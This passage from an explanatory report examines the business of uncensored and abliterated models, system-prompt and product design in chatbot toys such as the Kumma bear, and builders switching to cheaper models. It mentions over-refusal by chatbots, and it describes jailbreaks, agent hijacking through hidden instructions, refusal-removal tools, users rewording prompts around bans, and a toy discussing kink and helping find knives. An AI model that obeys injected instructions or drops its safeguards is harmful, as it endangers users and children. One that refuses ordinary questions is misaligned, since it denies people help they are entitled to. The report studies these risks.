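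Revenue from this trade is hard to estimate. Muah.AI, a roleplay site in that survey, had more than 14,000 active users and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. The researchers found only 183 accounts whose owners mentioned paying, which they treat as a minimum. If all 183 had paid the lowest price in the same month, the site would have taken in about $3,700.

### Venice.ai

Venice.ai, a much larger business, sells access to AI models through an app and an API, and promises privacy and few restrictions. It paid the creator of the Dolphin models to make an uncensored version of Mistral-Small-24B, an open-weight model from Mistral. Venice reports that the result refuses 2.2% of requests. Venice is therefore a builder that deliberately had another company's safeguards removed for a commercial product.

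Community accounts then repackaged Venice's model 73 times. 10a Labs also found 77 GitHub projects that used the model or Venice's API, including at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. Venice can't revoke access to the published copies the way it could with an API account.

When 10a Labs checked, Venice charged $0.20 per million input tokens for its main uncensored model and $0.50 for one meant for roleplay. At the lower price, the garden shop's 30 million input tokens a month would cost $6. Venice also sold a version of another open-weight model from which someone had removed the refusals using Heretic, a free tool.

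Investors put $65 million into Venice in July 2026 at a valuation of $1 billion. The company told SiliconANGLE that it had more than 3.5 million registered users, processed 1.3 trillion tokens a month and had become profitable in the first quarter (*Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI*, 2026).

Missing refusals do not account for all of this. Venice offers more than 200 models, including ordinary proprietary ones, and earns money from subscriptions, API access and a cryptocurrency that developers can use to reserve computing power. Some customers may come mainly for privacy, since Venice does not log their prompts. Even if it sold all 1.3 trillion tokens at $0.20 per million, they would bring in $260,000 a month, which is not much for a company with 45 employees. The uncensored model may attract customers who then pay for other things.

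Venice also does not fit well with the theory that firms with few assets have the most reason to drop safeguards, since it is worth $1 billion and has a lot to lose in a lawsuit. The company concedes that its lighter restrictions raise questions about misuse, and says it has built in some safeguards against illegal activity. But because it keeps no record of conversations, it would find it hard to investigate a complaint about one.

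### Abliteration

The Palo Alto start-up Abliteration, founded in 2025, shares its name with the method. On 31 August 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released earlier that month. It advertises this version for offensive cybersecurity and for testing AI agents, and keeps the limits on child sexual abuse and self-harm described earlier.

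The company claims on its website that its edit affects only refusals: "Everything else is left alone" (quoted in Wright). But Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found that removing refusals by the same method also changed how models from several families made decisions under uncertainty, across 21,600 decisions unrelated to harmful requests. The experiment predates GLM-5.3, so it doesn't show how this product behaves, but a buyer would be unwise to take the company's assurance on trust.

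According to the company's page *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, the service works with most software written for OpenAI's format, and plans start at $10 a month. A builder annoyed by refusals could therefore switch to it by changing little more than the address its application sends requests to.

Customers seem willing to pay extra for the missing refusals. Routeway's reseller listing, *Abliterated Model Large V2*, gives a price of $5.25 per million tokens for both input and output. That is close to the roughly $5 on the start-up's own page for an earlier model, *abliterated-model*. For the unmodified GLM-5.3, Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* lists $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. The garden shop's 10,000 monthly messages would cost about $173 at Routeway's price and $55 at Doubleword's. For short questions with very long answers, the premium shrinks toward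 20%.

These are list prices from two sellers and don't measure sales. There appears to be no reliable public figure for Abliteration's revenue. Competition may also reduce the premium. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter. A year later, AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offered modified versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from several competing hosts.

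### The argument over selling them

The main argument for these products is that defenders need to see what attackers would see. Devon, a co-founder of Abliteration, wants defenders to be able to "move as fast as possible" by modelling bad actors, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. To test whether its network would withstand an AI-written attack, a security team needs a model that will write one. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models help with security research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, added that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

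GitHub defends hosting the tools on similar grounds. The law firm Akerman quotes GitHub's view that code that can be misused can still have "educational value" and be a net benefit to security.

An attacker can buy the same help, however, and GLM-5.3 is unusually capable. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, did so in 56. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "alarming" that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, expects a grey market in which more companies resell other developers' models with the safeguards removed.

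Critics can also point to vetting as a way to serve defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. A seller of uncensored models could likewise ask customers who they are and what they are testing.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, objects to a few companies deciding who gets which models. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". His objection has some force against vetting buyers, since a small security firm or an independent researcher might not be approved. It is a weaker argument for selling to everyone, because a seller could accept small customers and still turn away those who won't say what they want the model for.

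How much harm a seller adds depends on what buyers could get without it. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer Z.ai, found that simple techniques got past the original model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. A skilled attacker therefore gains little from Abliteration's version. It matters more to people who lack the skill or patience to get around refusals. It also makes a dependable harmful application easier to run, because the builder doesn't have to maintain a workaround.

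Demand for these models comes from adults who write or read sexual fiction as well as from security testers. These adults can reasonably object when a model treats a legal story as dangerous, and roleplay was the most common service on the websites that Lin and colleagues found. But a model without refusals will also write illegal stories. Muah.AI bans prompts that involve child sexual abuse, and Lin and colleagues describe users who reworded their prompts to get past the ban. A site like this has to use rules and filters to replace a protection that the underlying model may have had when its provider released it.

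Other builders have good reason to object to over-refusal, as the complaints about Fable 5 illustrated. Wright argues that "doing away with safeguards altogether" is a reckless response. It certainly changes much more than is needed to fix the problem. A biology tutor whose chatbot refuses questions about viruses wants it to answer those questions, but abliteration also makes it more likely to help with fraud and malware. Narrower remedies exist, though a builder who uses someone else's API may have to wait for the provider to offer them.

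The critics have commercial and political motives too. In *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, Wright (2026) argues that fears about open-weight models stem at least as much from competition in the American AI industry as from safety concerns. Anthropic would gain if customers came to distrust free Chinese models. Independent tests are therefore valuable, and at least one exists. Fasano and colleagues note that a US government centre that assessed GLM-5.3 also found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

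Actual misuse is poorly documented, since nobody can monitor a model that runs on a private computer. NPR's evidence is anecdotal. In one example, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives. In another, a member of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone planning scam calls. Hunter has seen modified models respond cheerfully to talk of building a bomb, and worries less about the information they provide than about the encouragement. A lonely person who gets that response may go further than they would have without it.

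In *Guardrails Under Test*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Adam Hadley calls for legal obligations to extend to companies that host models for customers. Those companies have bank accounts, paying customers and servers they can switch off, so they are easier to hold to such obligations than an anonymous producer on Hugging Face.

### Profit or hobby

Hobbyists supply most of the models. Most producers have published one model and given it away, and Sokhansanj judged that most accounts belonged to individuals or small teams. Weidmann says his motive is opposition to a "stifling intellectual climate", not money. He is working to keep Heretic available in case Hugging Face removes abliterated models.

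Businesses often build on this free work. Private LLM, a paid app for Apple devices, advertises that it added a model made with Heretic within weeks of that tool overtaking older methods. Muah.AI ran on two renamed Dolphin models. Businesses also fund work that hobbyists then use, as Venice did when it paid Dolphin's creator. Some companies train their own models with refusals removed, including WhiteRabbitNeo, which makes models for offensive cybersecurity and publishes them on Hugging Face.

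The small models would remain available even if all these companies closed. Unpaid hobbyists made them, and about two-fifths of the uploads that 10a Labs counted have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good home computer.

Companies could also remove the safeguards themselves instead of relying on hobbyists. Vonk estimates that doing this to GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200. At the prices above, a host charging the garden shop's rate would make that much in extra revenue from roughly 100,000 messages, before its other costs. A busy companion app might send that many in an hour.

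Profit matters more for the largest models, which need expensive servers that few hobbyists own. Customers who want a model without refusals give a company a reason to pay for those servers every month. Without those customers, an uncensored GLM-5.3 would still be free to download, but far fewer people could use it.

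## How system prompts and product design change a model's behaviour

A builder can make a product safer or less safe than the model inside it without changing the model. The builder writes the system prompt, decides whether to install filters, sets how long a conversation may run and chooses whom to sell to. Consumer researchers found examples of both outcomes among the chatbot toys on sale for Christmas 2025.

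### How a model ranks its instructions

A model often has to weigh instructions from several parties. The garden shop tells its chatbot to discuss only garden machinery, a customer asks for help with a tax return, and the provider has trained the model on rules of its own. OpenAI settles such conflicts with the ranking described earlier. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide, lists the levels in order as root, system, developer (the builder) and user. OpenAI's public rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), also has a guideline level for some of the defaults that builders and users may override.

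The hard rules, which only OpenAI can change, sit at the top two levels. They are relatively few and mostly forbid things, such as helping someone make a bomb. The defaults include one against abusive language, but the model should generally roast a user who asks for it. The shop's chatbot should refuse to help with the tax return because the builder's instructions take priority over the customer's, and it should refuse to help make a bomb even if the shop tells it to.

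Anthropic has a similar ranking and calls builders "operators". According to ConductAtlas' *Operator and User Softcoded Permission Hierarchy*, which summarises the rules for Claude Sonnet 5, operators can loosen or tighten the model's default behaviour within Anthropic's limits. Users can adjust it further only as far as the operator permits.

Some of Anthropic's rules protect users from the builder, or "operator". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) allows an operator to restrict what Claude helps with but not to turn it against users. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should not manipulate them, for instance by inventing a deadline to close a sale. An operator may give Claude another name and personality, but Anthropic's principles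 still apply.

Even a model that followed these rules perfectly couldn't check what a builder tells it. It would have little evidence against a system prompt that describes every user as a nurse, and it may never get information showing that its users are four years old if the system prompt leaves that out.

### Lowering safety without editing the model

Giving a model a permissive persona can make it less cautious. A warning about drugs suits a pharmacy's chatbot but would be out of character for a gangster in a story, so a model that plays the gangster well may leave it out. Qi and colleagues' always-obedient assistant was also a persona, but they trained it into the model's weights, so their result doesn't show how much effect a persona in a system prompt would have.

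A builder can also instruct the model to favour sales or longer conversations. Such instructions rarely mention the harm they might do, which makes them harder for a model to judge than an openly harmful request. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, a paper from November 2026, includes a test that sets a model's assigned goal against one of 18 harms, such as switching off a hospital's patient monitors for an hour. Some versions state the harm in the prompt, while another gives the model the facts and a set of software tools and leaves it to work out that the action is harmful. An instruction to keep customers talking is more like the second kind, because it doesn't mention that a customer might need to sleep.

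Some toys behave as if they had such an instruction. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested chatbot toys from three companies. One of them, a robot called Miko 3, displayed four suggestions after each exchange, and the fourth sometimes led to content that required a $14.99 monthly subscription. When a researcher asked how it would feel if they left, the robot answered that it would be "very sad". When a researcher said they wanted to go and play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the company had designed this to hold a child's attention. The software may simply have reacted to the word "play".

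Long conversations weaken safeguards even if the builder doesn't intend it. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Part of the reason may be that the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the text the model processes. A model keeps no memory between messages, so the builder's software normally resends the earlier conversation with each new one. A 300-word system prompt makes up half the text after 300 words of conversation, but only about 5% after 6,000.

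A long conversation also gives the model more chances to fail. If each sensitive question had a constant 2% chance of a bad answer, 30 such questions would produce at least one bad answer about 45% of the time. A builder that tests its product with single questions would miss both effects.

Filters could catch some of these answers, but a builder might not install any. OpenAI told PIRG that it provides companies with some tools to detect harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy companies were required to use the tools or did use them.

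Finally, the builder may sell to people the model was not prepared for. An explanation of bondage is suitable sex education for an adult who asks for it, but not for a small child talking to a teddy bear. OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, yet it let companies build children's toys on them, on condition that they "keep minors safe". The builder then has to use its system prompt and filters to provide whatever protection the model's training lacks.

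The usual tests of a safety margin can miss this problem. "Where are the knives kept?" is a harmless question from an adult, so it wouldn't appear on a standard list of harmful requests. A model could refuse everything on such a list and still be unfit for a toy. Common Sense Media (2026) tested AI toys with children in mind and judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate for kids, although every toy had guardrails. That figure depends on what the testers asked, and ordinary play would probably produce a lower one.

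### The Kumma bear

The best-documented failure of this kind involved Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model through a website. It had no age setting, and FoloToy, unlike some competitors, did not claim on its website to have robust guardrails. PIRG compared Kumma with Miko 3 and with Curio's stuffed rocket Grok, which is unrelated to xAI's model of that name, and published its findings on 13 November 2025. PIRG also bought a fourth toy, but it could not stay online long enough to test.

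| | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $99 | $199 | $99 |
| Underlying model | Unclear; the fine print names OpenAI and Perplexity | Unclear | GPT-4o by default |
| Dangerous objects it helped to find | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Plastic bags, matches, knives, pills |
| Mature topics in long conversations | Kept to clear limits | Retained too little of the conversation for a topic to build up | Discussed sex explicitly and raised new topics |

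Kumma often advised caution but gave the potentially dangerous information anyway. When asked where to find knives, it advised getting help from an adult but also suggested looking in a kitchen drawer or a knife block. With Mistral Large selected, it gave numbered steps for lighting a match and warned that matches are for grown-ups. Murray and colleagues recorded the answers about knives and pills on the default model, GPT-4o, though some later coverage attributed them to Mistral's model.

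In short exchanges about sex, drugs and violence, all three toys tended to dodge the question or send the user to an adult, though Kumma usually gave some information first. Kumma behaved differently in conversations lasting between ten minutes and an hour. In one, a researcher moved from a children's cartoon to dating and then mentioned "kink". Kumma listed several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In others it explained sexual positions and, without being asked, brought up role-play between teachers and students and between parents and children.

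Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask their researchers' questions, some of which were persistent, but they were surprised by how readily the bear escalated. They present these conversations as samples because the toys' answers varied between attempts, so the tests do not show how often an ordinary owner would get such answers.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days. A representative told PIRG that the developer had violated OpenAI's policies, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics*. FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and announced a company-wide safety audit.

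The bear was back on sale at the same price before the end of November. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that FoloToy described the audit as a "full week of rigorous review" and said it had upgraded its content moderation and added safety rules through its cloud system.

It is less clear which model the bear used when it went back on sale. FoloToy's website named Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore-based FoloToy's 'Kumma' AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025). But Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the options on the page where owners choose a model. Both observations could be right, because the default may have differed from the options. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension.

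The repair seems to have worked. In December, PIRG reported that Kumma no longer taught children about kinks or how to light matches (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). When PIRG tested the bear again for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). By then the company was also facing questions about children's data. In a letter of 11 February 2026, the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026) pressed its chief executive for more information about questions that senators had first sent in December.

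Landymore suspects that the newer model accounts for most of the improvement. FoloToy appears to have changed the model, the filters and the safety rules at about the same time, so the before-and-after tests can't separate their effects. If the rules and filters fixed the bear, other toymakers could fix their toys without changing models. But if GPT-5.1 fixed it, a toy still running on an older model might stay unsafe however carefully its maker wrote the system prompt.

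### Economics or carelessness

FoloToy had no obvious commercial reason to want these conversations. A companion app for adults can earn money from sexual content, but teddy bears are bought by parents, who would be horrified by it. If economics contributed to the failure, it must have been because the company saved money and time by not preventing it.

A company could have afforded the computing, though it could reasonably dislike the expense. At the price Kireyev paid to check chatbot replies, about $0.30 per thousand, filtering 50 replies a day would cost about 45 cents a month. That is about 9% of the $4.90 monthly subscription FoloToy was introducing. For an owner who never subscribed, the filter would cost the company about $5.40 a year on a bear that sold for $99.

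Testing would have taken more effort, and FoloToy added to the work by letting owners choose the model. Twenty hour-long conversations with each of four models, for example, would take 80 hours, and the company would have to repeat them whenever a provider updated its model. A small toymaker might well skip this before the Christmas season.

Still, the $99 price did not force this outcome. Curio charged the same, also seems to have used OpenAI's technology, and sold a toy that kept to its limits. FoloToy needed only about a week to make the improvements once it had a reason to, which suggests it had not closely examined what its bear would do in a long conversation. No public evidence shows that it knew about the problem and chose not to spend money fixing it.

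Carelessness explains the Kumma case at least as well as a calculation about profit does. But the two explanations overlap, because a company has less reason to be careful when it loses nothing by its mistakes. Until PIRG published its tests, Kumma's faults apparently did very little harm to FoloToy's business. Afterwards, FoloToy lost a provider and part of its Christmas sales because of the faults, and it fixed them.

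PIRG found in December 2025 that the Smart AI Bunny, made by the Shenzhen company Alilo, would also discuss kink. Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review". A year later the bunny, marketed for children as young as 3, again gave sexually explicit answers, and its filters again became less reliable as conversations went on. Alilo already knew about the problem by then, although it may have tried to fix the toy and failed.

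Alilo may also have been at less risk of losing its model. It advertised the bunny as using GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with the company and had seen no activity from Alilo's domain. If Alilo was getting the model through an intermediary, or was not using it at all, OpenAI could not simply close its account as it had closed FoloToy's. The threat of losing a model could explain the contrast between the two companies, but two cases are too few to prove it.

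Shops can also put pressure on toymakers. On 23 November 2026 more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found more than 50 on Amazon's American site, many promoted for children as young as 3 while showing age settings of 16 to 18. Ten days later, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported that Amazon was removing many of them and introducing strict safety checks. A toymaker that depends on Amazon now has a financial reason to test. Amazon's checks would not have caught Kumma in 2025, when PIRG found the bear on sale through FoloToy's own website.

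### Products safer than their models

The surest way to keep a toy from giving a bad answer is to write all its answers in advance. Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, answered a child by playing the most relevant of thousands of scripted lines, so it could not discuss bondage unless a writer had scripted it. (Mattel later withdrew the doll after a backlash over hacking and privacy.) The doll was also much less flexible than a chatbot, which can respond to questions nobody at the company foresaw.

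Most builders want something in between, and the two better-behaved toys in PIRG's first test show how they can get it. Curio's Grok often replied that it wasn't sure, then changed the subject or offered one of its preset games. Miko 3 normally retained nothing from one prompt to the next. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and immediately asked what that colour was, it didn't know. Murray and colleagues note that this may make the toy less engaging, but it also prevents a conversation from gradually drifting towards a topic the toy would have avoided at the start. Intentionally or not, Miko made its product safer by giving up some of what makes a chatbot appealing.

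A limit enforced by the builder's software can be more dependable than a system prompt, which works only if the model follows it. For example, a model may fail to follow a system prompt that forbids discussion of weapons, but if the software clears the conversation after every few messages, the cleared messages can no longer steer the model into unsafe replies.

The garden shop could use both. Its system prompt already confines the chatbot to the shop's products. Its programmer could also have the software search the manuals first and, if it finds no relevant page, send a fixed reply without calling the model. Suppose only 10 of 100 harmful requests get past this step, and the model answers 3% of the harmful requests it receives. The shop's customers would then receive 0.3 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests instead of 3. The real figure would probably be higher, since the requests that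 get through look most like questions about machinery, and the model may be worse at recognising that those are harmful.

Narrowing the product can also reduce over-refusal. A model deployed by a shop that sells hedge trimmers is less likely to refuse a question about sharpening blades if its instructions describe the shop. The shop also loses almost nothing when its chatbot declines to discuss anything else, which is unusual for a safeguard. A companion app, however, sells open-ended conversation, so each limit removes part of what its customers pay for.

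Narrow products still fail in ways that their builders don't expect. With aggressive prompting, a New York Times reporter's friend got another Curio toy to say where people might keep bleach, knives, matches and guns at home. Even with the user's age set to 5, Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the abbreviation for a shooting game meant for players 17 and over. When a researcher told it to dance, it described how players in the game taunt each other. The mistake began in the speech recognition, before the model had a request to refuse.

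A safety setting may also fail to work as advertised. The maker of Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, claims that the toy's Minor Mode stops it from taking new photos. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the pet photographed a researcher while Minor Mode was on.

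## Choosing cheaper models with weaker safeguards

A builder can make its product less safe without altering any model, by switching to one that refuses fewer harmful requests. The garden-machinery shop, for example, might move its chatbot from Claude Fable 5.1 to the open-weight GLM-5.3 to save money, without fine-tuning the new model or removing its refusals. Z.ai's safety training would be intact, but if GLM-5.3 refused fewer harmful requests than Claude did, the chatbot would be less safe than before.

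The shop may also lose a second layer of protection. Anthropic runs classifiers around its models, but a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 comes without any. A test for damage from customisation would miss both losses, because the new model behaves as its provider intended. The shop would have to compare the new chatbot with the old one to notice them.

### The monthly bill

At the list prices given earlier, the shop's 10,000 monthly messages cost $450 on Fable 5.1 and $55 on GLM-5.3 rented from a hosting company. The table also includes a larger service that handles 80,000 messages of the same length a day, and a filter priced at the $0.30 per thousand replies that Kireyev paid for automated checks.

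| Messages a month | Fable 5.1 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $450 | $55 | $58 |
| 2.4 million | $108,000 | $13,250 | $13,970 |

Running the filter costs less than 1% of what a builder saves by switching to a cheaper model, and it would cost less than 10% even at ten times the price. A builder that switches to save money can therefore afford to run a replacement filter, though it still has to find, install and test one.

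For this shop, price is a much stronger reason to change models than refusals were. Refusals cost it an assumed $60 a month in profit, while the cheaper model saves it $395 a month. If we again assume that a dangerous answer reported in the newspapers would cost the shop $30,000, switching is profitable as long as it adds less than a 1.3% chance of such an incident each month, or about one incident every six years.

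List prices can mislead because models differ in how many tokens they use for the same job and how well they do it. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a test of cancer-treatment decisions, calculated costs from the tokens each model actually used. The full test cost $20.68 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $3.73 on GLM-5.1, an older model in the same family as GLM-5.3. Claude scored 0.372 and GLM 0.325, so Claude cost about 5.5 times as much for a score about 14% higher.

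The cheaper model is not always Chinese or open-weight. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the US government. In September 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). By 2026, however, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than other models of similar capability.

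### How far builders have switched

The most detailed account of named companies comes from an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), led by their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. The committees collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and published the results on 20 November 2026.

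Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

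DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. If most builders are in that position, they can switch models whenever prices change and switch back if they discover a safety problem.

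Three companies are too few to show how common this is, especially since the committees chose them as illustrations. The investigation began after Airbnb's chief executive said publicly that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen (Washington Examiner, *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, 2026). We also don't know how many of DoorDash's 25 families replaced a safer model and how many do work that no model did before.

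Broader figures show rapid growth but are hard to convert into market share. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' finding that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a hobbyist may download a model and never run it, while Airbnb can serve all its customers from one copy. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of weekly tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025, and the later estimate for June 2026 was more than half, but OpenRouter carries only about 1% of all use. Sales figures don't help much either, because neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything.

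### The purpose of the House report

The chairmen wrote their press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), to persuade. Its headline is "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". They compare the models to equipment from Huawei, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove, and they want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. China also has an interest in the argument. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven.

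The company details are still useful because they come largely from the companies themselves, but they are evidence about adoption. None of the report's five main findings is that Airbnb's, DoorDash's or Cursor's products became more likely to answer harmful requests. The chairmen are mostly concerned with dependence on China, copying of American models and hacking. They cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. That example shows what a criminal can do with an open-weight model, but not what happens when a travel company uses one for customer support.

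The committees also cite an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model, GLM-5.3, from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. A builder that merely switches to GLM-5.3 gets the original version, which has the higher refusal rate.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, went further, saying that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The Airbnb case fits this claim poorly. The committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, so Airbnb had dealt with at least one security concern.

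### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) and found large differences in safeguards. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

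The same evaluation tested whether agents, which are models that can use software tools such as email, could be hijacked. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, to make it do the attacker's task instead of the user's. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

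For a shopping or travel assistant, hijacking is probably a greater risk than jailbreaking. Few people ask Airbnb's assistant for malware, and those who want it can get it more easily elsewhere. But if an assistant reads messages from strangers and can access customers' records, an attacker could hijack it to steal those records.

The evaluation also had a political purpose. It responded to President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it by saying "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but CAISI used some private tests that outsiders can't easily repeat. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* also noted that the testers ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than using the company's own service. The results therefore apply best to builders that download the weights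 and add no safeguards.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a newer evaluation, found more mixed results. It tested the model on 30 hacking-related requests with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. However, when an automated system tailored attacks to each model, they succeeded sooner on GLM-5.2 than on the closed American models.

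GLM-5.2 did worse in two other tests. It never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without openly malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. A builder that looked only at the first result would think that choosing GLM-5.2 had weakened its safeguards very little.

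CAISI ran the American models in these safeguard tests with their providers' filters on and the open-weight models without added filters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of weaker training from that of missing filters. It is still the right comparison for a builder deciding whether to leave an API and run a model itself, because that builder would lose the provider's filters too. It is less informative for a builder that would install its own filter or rent the model from a host that already has one. CAISI acknowledges that hosted versions might give different results.

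*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Moonshot's model did not stop it from attempting exploit development or attacks on a simulated network. The British and American government testers had switched off the filters on the closed American models they also tested, to measure those models' full capabilities. The result therefore shows that Kimi K3's safeguards are permissive about hacking, but not how much protection a builder would lose by switching to it.

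Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3, described earlier, did include such a comparison. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that usually got past that model's safeguards failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This looks much worse for Z.ai than CAISI's finding that the previous version withstood public jailbreaks fairly well. The newer version may be weaker, or the two teams' requests and techniques may explain the difference. A test by someone who doesn't compete with Z.ai could help settle this.

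### Comparisons by other researchers

Outside government, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a robot that assists patients. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. Every model in the middle half of the proprietary group had a lower violation rate than the median open-weight model, so a few excellent models don't explain the gap.

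Model age may explain some of the difference. The worst proprietary model, an old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a violation rate of 93.3%, similar to the rates of the least safe open-weight models. A builder choosing today would compare this year's models, so a median across models of many ages and sizes could overstate or understate how much safety the builder would lose by choosing a cheaper one.

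A builder can also lose safety by switching between two models from the same company. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents built on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. Attacks succeeded 70.0% of the time when the harmful instruction came directly and 32.8% when it came indirectly. The model was substantially less safe than every proprietary model in the study, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 running on the same software. It still usually refused to write openly malicious code, but it often complied with requests to steal credentials or weaken access permissions when they were presented as routine work.

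American models can have a similar weakness, so a rule that banned only Chinese developers' models would still let builders choose one that does.

### Reasons other than price

Economic pressure is less to blame if builders would have moved to these models anyway. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes a letter to DoorDash in which the committee chairmen recognise competitive capabilities and greater customisation, as well as lower costs, as reasons for choosing such models.

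Capability helps explain why builders choose Chinese models over American open-weight ones. Both can be free to download, so the price of the model itself doesn't explain the choice. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. A company that had decided to run its own model would have good reason to look at those six first.

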